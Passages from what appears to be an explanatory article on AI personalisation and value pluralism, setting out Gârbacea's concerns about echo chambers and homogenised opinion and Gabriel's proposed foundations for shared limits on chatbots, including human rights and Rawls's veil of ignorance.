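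One user who hears only opinions they agree with does little harm to others, but Gârbacea fears that if everyone did this, people would lose the shared knowledge they need for public debate. She sees the opposite danger, too much uniformity, in models trained on pooled preferences, and cites a 2026 study in which essays that stayed neutral on contested questions became nearly 70% more common after extensive use of language models. She therefore wants personalisation with explicit requirements for diversity, and thinks public deliberation with a right to challenge the outcome could make these requirements legitimate.

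Gabriel suggests several foundations for shared limits. One is human rights, which have support in many cultures. But the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid serious wrongs, so they give little guidance on subtler questions. They were also written for governments, and it is unclear how they apply to a chatbot. A second possible foundation is voting and discussion. A third is to ask what rules people would choose if they did not know who they would be, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls called the veil of ignorance.

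People behind the veil of ignorance, who did not know whether they would be reading a partner's messages or having their own read, would probably forbid the chatbot to help. The veil is less useful for deciding how much disagreement a chatbot should expose its users to. Everyone would gain something from hearing agreeable opinions and lose something if public debate deteriorated, so people behind the veil would still have to decide which mattered more.
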